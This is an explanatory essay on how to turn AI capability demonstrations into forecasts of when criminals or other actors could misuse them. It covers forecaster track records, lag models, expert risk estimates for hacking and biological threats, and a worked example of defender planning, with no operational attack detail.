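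| Heelan's agents write exploits for an unknown flaw, January 2026 | The same report, May 2026 | 4 months |
| A model first completes The Last Ones unaided, April 2026 | Anthropic notices spies using AI for most of a campaign, September 2025 | −7 months |
| o3 outscores most virologists, April 2025 | First known biological attack with meaningful help from AI | More than 19 months so far |

The lag was negative because the spies made the difficult decisions themselves and built a harness that let the model do the rest, so they did not need a model that could work unaided. Most attackers do not need full autonomy either, so a model that fails a test requiring it may still be useful for misuse.

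The last row differs from the others because its lag has no recorded end. The time elapsed so far would normally be a lower bound, but only if an attack or a serious attempt would have become known. An attempt that failed in private would not appear in the data.

Even with perfect detection, the quiet period would be weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. Suppose serious biological attacks happen on average once every ten years without AI. The chance of seeing none in 20 months is then about 85%. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would still be 72%. A period with no attacks is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if AI has no effect as it is if AI doubles the rate.

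## How to discount a demonstration in a forecast or threat model

To discount a demonstration, a forecaster estimates how long it will be before people can use the ability and how likely it is that they never will. The record of recent AI forecasts suggests that applying a large discount by habit is risky, though many people do so because laboratory results so often disappoint.

### How forecasters have done

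Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real bug reports and feature requests | 88% | 80.9% |
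| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, 40 tasks from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on most benchmarks but much too low on Cybench and revenue. The median forecaster also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. This miss is weaker evidence of a mistake, because things with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Developers took precautions that year because they could not rule out a danger, so the higher rating doesn't prove that the danger was real.

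Some forecasters got Cybench scores wrong because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny. The revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure, but that explains only part of the error. Revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and even the forecasters who expected it to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion from that starting point.

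Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the median forecast for Cybench was still 20 points too low. Halving the expected gain to allow for hype would have lowered the forecast to about 48% and increased the error to more than 30 points.

Other groups have also underestimated test results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks, and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, underestimated it most. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after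 the survey closed, though the questions change over time and later sets may be harder.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a similar example. In a survey that opened in April 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

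Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

There is little reason to assume that test scores will rise slowly. The discount belongs on the step from test scores to practical use, where forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress and have much less data to learn from.

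### Adding time between a benchmark and real ability

One way to estimate that step is to list the abilities a benchmark leaves out and ask how long each will take to develop. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) did this in *Timelines Forecast*, for the AI Futures Project, to estimate when a leading developer would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do all the coding its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours per problem. They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, would close each remaining gap. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

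| Gap still to close | Lifland's median (months) | Lifland's 80% range | FutureSearch's median (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 2 to 144 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 0.8 to 45 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI development | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 1 to 48 | 13.5 |
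| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 1 to 30 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. The forecast came from a simulation, which drew a length for each gap at random and added them up. The draws were correlated, because if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. The simulation then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development. Finally, it subtracted between a week and six months, because developers' internal models are ahead of the public ones that testers measure.

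Wide ranges are appropriate because most of these figures are guesses. The calculation also contained a programming error that exaggerated the speed-up from AI and made the median about nine months too early. Lifland had already allowed for unknown mistakes by choosing an overall median of 2030, although the simulation gave December 2028. In 2026 Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate.

The August 2026 update puts most weight on a different method, which starts from usefulness at work instead of a benchmark. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a developer's software engineers. The simplest version assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

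months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and that AI would need an uplift of 20 to take over coding entirely. That gives a wait of about 21 months. But he puts the lower bound for current uplift at 1.04, based on METR's second productivity trial, and starting from there the wait is 44 months. The method needs no separate allowance for the difference between tests and work, but it depends heavily on how much AI helps now, which programmers have badly misjudged.

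The gap also varies with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, so a delay estimated for software work in general could be more than a year too long for easily checked work.

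### Why the 69-year gap is not a measured lag

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is a tempting source for the discount because it seems to give separate dates for ability and for its use. It surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116.

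Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every job are not an estimate of how long society needs to adopt AI. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the two dates should have been close together.

Grace and colleagues don't know why they weren't. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and considered adoption. The question about occupations also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Wording certainly affected other answers. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put the 50% date for all tasks 34 years away, while those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. The survey therefore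 provides some evidence about when researchers expect the ability, but none about the lag between ability and adoption.

### Turning a score into an attacker's chance of success

Threat modellers have to connect a score to harm. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to do this by asking security experts what a given score would mean for an attacker.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), experts estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would succeed at one step, creating and installing malicious software. Their estimates were 25% without AI, 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest relevant Cybench tasks. Only seven experts gave complete answers, they disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood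 the question.

All these figures assume that the group can use the model's dangerous abilities, so the lag has to enter separately:

chance of success = (chance of access × success with AI) + (chance of no access × success without it)

If a model would raise a group's chance of success from 25% to 50%, but the group has only a 30% chance of having access to it by a certain date, the group's overall chance of success on that date is 32.5%. Using 50% would assume that the group already has access.

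*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger SaferAI study, extends the method to nine kinds of attack. It calculates expected damage from four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Because these factors are multiplied, expected damage nearly triples if AI raises each one by 30% (1.3⁴ = 2.86).

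Nine human experts made estimates for one of the attacks, ransomware against small companies. Language models simulating experts made the estimates for the others. Both groups assessed the ransomware attack, and the humans expected much larger increases in total risk than the models did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

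Forecasters have linked biological risk to both benchmark scores and laboratory trial results. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which covers forecasts about a laboratory trial, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with only a doubling of the risk of an outbreak.

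It is odd for a written test to raise the estimate more than proof that AI helps people in a laboratory. The two studies had different participants and questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give some reason to think the experts put too much weight on the test score. After seeing the results of the mid-2025 trial, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk.

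Human trials take months, and developers may replace a model before its trial ends. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating each new model's uplift from its scores. Testers would run new human trials as spot checks, or when an estimate passed a preset limit. This would be cheaper, but it would work only while the relationship between scores and uplift stayed the same.

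### When testers notice late

The calculations so far assume that testers know when a model gains an ability. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models what happens when they can't afford the tests that would show it. In the simulation, a task that takes a person twice as long costs twice as much to run, and testers short of money drop the hardest tasks first. Its danger threshold is a time horizon of roughly two weeks.

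Bova compares two ways of judging whether a model has crossed that threshold. The first adds up success rates, giving more weight to harder tasks, and signals a crossing when the total reaches a fixed level. If testers drop the hardest tasks, the total leaves out the points for those tasks, so the signal comes late or never. The second method fits a curve to the results, as METR does, to estimate performance on longer tasks. In the simulation, it detected the crossing on time even with a tight budget.

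That comparison favours the curve, because the simulated models' success rates follow a curve of the same shape. The second method could also be wrong if real models suddenly got worse or better on tasks longer than any the testers had tried. Still, testers can avoid the first method's obvious flaw by recording how hard each task is.

An average detection lag can mislead. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) defines the expected lag only for threshold crossings that testers eventually notice. If testers notice half of all crossings after two months and never notice the rest, the average lag is two months, but half of the crossings come with no warning.

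### A procedure for estimating the delay

The following steps turn a demonstration into a forecast for a particular user.

1. Name the actor, the task and the reliability the actor needs. "Criminals could use this for hacking" is too vague to date.
2. Choose the event that starts the clock. If the lags run from the developer's first success in the laboratory, subtract the time that passed before the public demonstration.
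3. Add up the lags that have to follow one another. Where several things can happen at the same time, count only the longest.
4. Estimate separately the chance that the capability never reaches this actor.
5. Give the delay a range, then calculate the chance of availability by each date that matters.

The first step should account for the actor's patience. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) grades attackers by how long they pursue a goal, including preparation. For hacking, its rough guide is the time intruders spend in a network before anyone discovers them. About 42% of intrusions lasted no more than a week, and about 12% lasted more than six months. These figures leave out preparation and may reflect how quickly defenders detect intruders as much as how long intruders are willing to stay. But a group that moves on after a week won't spend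 three months learning to use a difficult tool.

The subtraction in the second step is unnecessary for most published lags for open-weight models, which already leave out the developer's head start.

Uncertain steps that run in parallel take longer to complete together than their individual estimates suggest. If a group has a 50% chance of getting hardware within two months and an independent 50% chance of finding a skilled operator in that time, it has only a 25% chance of having both by then, so the median wait for both is longer than two months.

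A forecast needs a separate probability that a group will never be able to use the demonstrated capability. Police may arrest the group, targets may fix the weakness, or the work may need a skill that nobody in the group can learn. Raising the median delay to account for these possibilities understates the chance of early use and still implies that the group will eventually succeed.

### A worked example

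Suppose a developer announces that its new closed model broke into a test network in about half of its attempts. A criminal group wants to do the same to real companies, but it can't get past the model's safeguards, and it needs an 80% success rate because failures would alert its targets. The numbers below are illustrative, though the first two lags are close to ones researchers have measured.

- An open-weight model matches the closed one seven months after the developer's first success.
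- Open-weight models take another six months to go from 50% to 80% reliability.
- The group then spends two months testing its tools and one month renting hardware. It does both at once, so only the two months count.
- The developer had the model for three months before announcing it.

The median delay from the announcement is 7 + 6 + 2 − 3 = 12 months. Adding medians is exact only if the lags all tend to be long or short together. If they vary independently, the true median is usually somewhat longer, because a very long lag adds more time than a very short one saves.

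A lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice for the range. It treats half the median and twice the median as equally large misses, never gives a negative delay, and allows a few very long ones. If sigma, the parameter that sets its spread, is 0.8, the middle 80% of delays run from about 4 to 33 months.

Finally, suppose the group has a 60% chance of ever getting the capability. The chance that it has it by month *t* is then:

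P(t) = 0.6 × Φ(ln(t ÷ 12) ÷ 0.8)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. At six months, ln(0.5) ÷ 0.8 is −0.87, and 19% of the curve lies below that, so the chance is 0.6 × 19%, or 12%. The chance rises to 30% at 12 months and 48% at 24.

If the capability arrives at all, the median delay is 12 months, but the overall chance that it has arrived doesn't reach 50% until month 26. Quoting the 12-month median without the 60% chance that the capability ever arrives is therefore misleading.

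The forecast should also fall as time passes without the group gaining the capability. If the group still lacks it after a year, the chance that the group ever succeeds falls from 60% to 43% (0.30 ÷ 0.70), and after two years to 22%. This holds only if observers would know that the group had succeeded, and with criminals they often wouldn't.

### Cheap retries and laboratory work

The same demonstration can need a very different discount for a different actor or task. Suppose a second group wants to find flaws in software that it can run on its own computers. A failed attempt costs a few dollars and alerts nobody, so the group doesn't have to wait for 80% reliability, and it can test its tools as it goes. That leaves a delay of 7 − 3 = 4 months. With many such groups active and little to stop them, a 90% chance that at least one gets the capability seems reasonable. The delay could be even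 shorter if a weaker model is enough.

Now suppose the demonstration is a high score on a written biology test, and a small group without laboratory experience wants to use the model's advice for dangerous work. The group may be able to use the model on the day of its release, so almost all the delay comes from acquiring materials and learning to do the work. Mid-2025 models did not clearly change how many novices completed a set of laboratory tasks, and even well-funded weapons programmes have often failed. A 25% chance of ever succeeding, a median of 48 months and a sigma of 1 are guesses that allow for these difficulties. They may be too pessimistic or much too generous.

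| Threat | Chance of ever arriving | Median delay | By 6 months | By 12 months | By 24 months | By 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who must avoid alarms | 60% | 12 months | 12% | 30% | 48% | 59% |
| Cheap retries on private copies | 90% | 4 months | 62% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Laboratory-bound novices | 25% | 48 months | 0.5% | 2% | 6% | 15% |

After six months, the threat that is easy to retry is more than 100 times as likely to have arrived as the one that depends on laboratory work. Applying one standard discount to all "dangerous AI capabilities" would greatly underestimate the first threat and greatly overestimate the second.

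These are chances that someone has the capability, not that they use it or cause a given amount of harm.

### When defenders should be ready

To be accurate, a forecaster should report the whole distribution of possible dates. Defenders need a single date to work towards, which should usually be early because preparing too late tends to harm them more than preparing too early.

Suppose a defence costs *c* a month to run and prevents harm of *h* a month once attackers have the capability. In any month, the expected benefit is *h* times the chance that they have it by then. The defence is therefore worth running once:

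P(t) > c ÷ h

For a defence that costs $1 million a month and takes four months to build, the first group in the table gives these dates:

| Harm prevented each month | Chance at which the defence pays | Be ready by | Start building |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | Month 2.2 | 1.8 months before the announcement |
| $10 million | 10% | Month 5.5 | Month 1.5 |
| $2 million | 50% | Month 26 | Month 22 |
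| $1.5 million | 67% | Never | Never |

The start date is the early percentile minus the preparation time. In the first row, that date falls before the announcement, so defenders should begin at once and use temporary measures, such as disconnecting the most exposed systems. In the last row, the defence is never worthwhile because the chance of availability never exceeds 60%.

An insurer setting a price for the next two years needs to estimate how long the group will have the capability during that period. Averaged over every possible arrival date, including never, this is about 6.4 of the 24 months. If the insurer treated the defenders' planning date of month 5.5 as the expected arrival, it would count 18.5 months of exposure and charge nearly three times too much. Planning for an early date is sensible for defenders when preparing late would do more harm than preparing early, but that date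 is a biased forecast of arrival.

### False precision, double counting and false alarms

Critics can fairly say that such calculations make guesses look like measurements. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project's newer model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The project's published dates have also swung. Its December update, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

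A forecast should show how much its result depends on each input. In the worked example, changing the median delay to 8 or 18 months moves the 12-month probability from 30% to 42% or 18%. Changing sigma, which sets the spread of the delay, leaves the 30% figure the same but changes when defenders need to be ready. If they need to be ready by the time the probability reaches 10%, they have until month 7.4 with a sigma of 0.5, but only until month 3.8 with a sigma of 1.2. A forecaster should therefore say "about three in ten" rather than "30.0%", and defenders should worry more about the spread than the median.

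An official who decides, without giving numbers, that a threat is too distant to prepare for has still assumed something about how likely it is and how much harm waiting would do, and nobody else can check those assumptions. If the forecast instead uses only a few stated numbers, others can at least see which one they dispute.

Double counting is a more serious practical problem because it can bias a forecast in one direction. A forecaster might mark a score down because the test was tidier than real work, then add six months for the model to learn to handle untidy work. Either correction may be reasonable, but together they count the same weakness twice. A forecaster can also easily add one delay for prices to fall and another for reliability to rise, although a cheaper model lets the user make more attempts and so reach an acceptable success rate sooner.

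Forecasters can help avoid counting the same delay twice by writing down the event that ends each lag and asking whether it could already have happened when the previous lag ended. Lifland and Jurkovic did something similar by defining most milestones as the previous milestone plus a new difficulty. Murray and colleagues sometimes left out an attacker's skill at avoiding detection when their estimates for other steps already included it.

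False alarms are harder to avoid. Defenders who prepare at a 10% threshold will usually be ready before the capability arrives, and in the worked example there is a 40% chance that it never does. The money may still be well spent, just as fire insurance is worth buying for a house that doesn't burn down. But *c* should include the harms of acting early as well as the money spent, and some of those harms are easy to forget. Restricting open-weight models, for instance, would harm people who need to keep their data private or adapt a model to their own work, two benefits that AISI lists. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning.

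Defenders can reduce these costs by starting with measures that are useful anyway, such as installing fixes faster and keeping good backups. They can delay expensive or restrictive measures until a particular event makes the threat more likely. In the example, that could be the release of an open-weight model that matches the demonstration. If it came four months after the announcement, as expected, the median wait would be down to eight months, and there would be one less reason to think the capability might never arrive.

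Warnings should also include their odds. An agency that says "be ready by June" looks foolish if nothing has happened by July. It could instead say that there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack tool by June and that waiting would be far worse than preparing, so that nobody is surprised if no tool has appeared by July.
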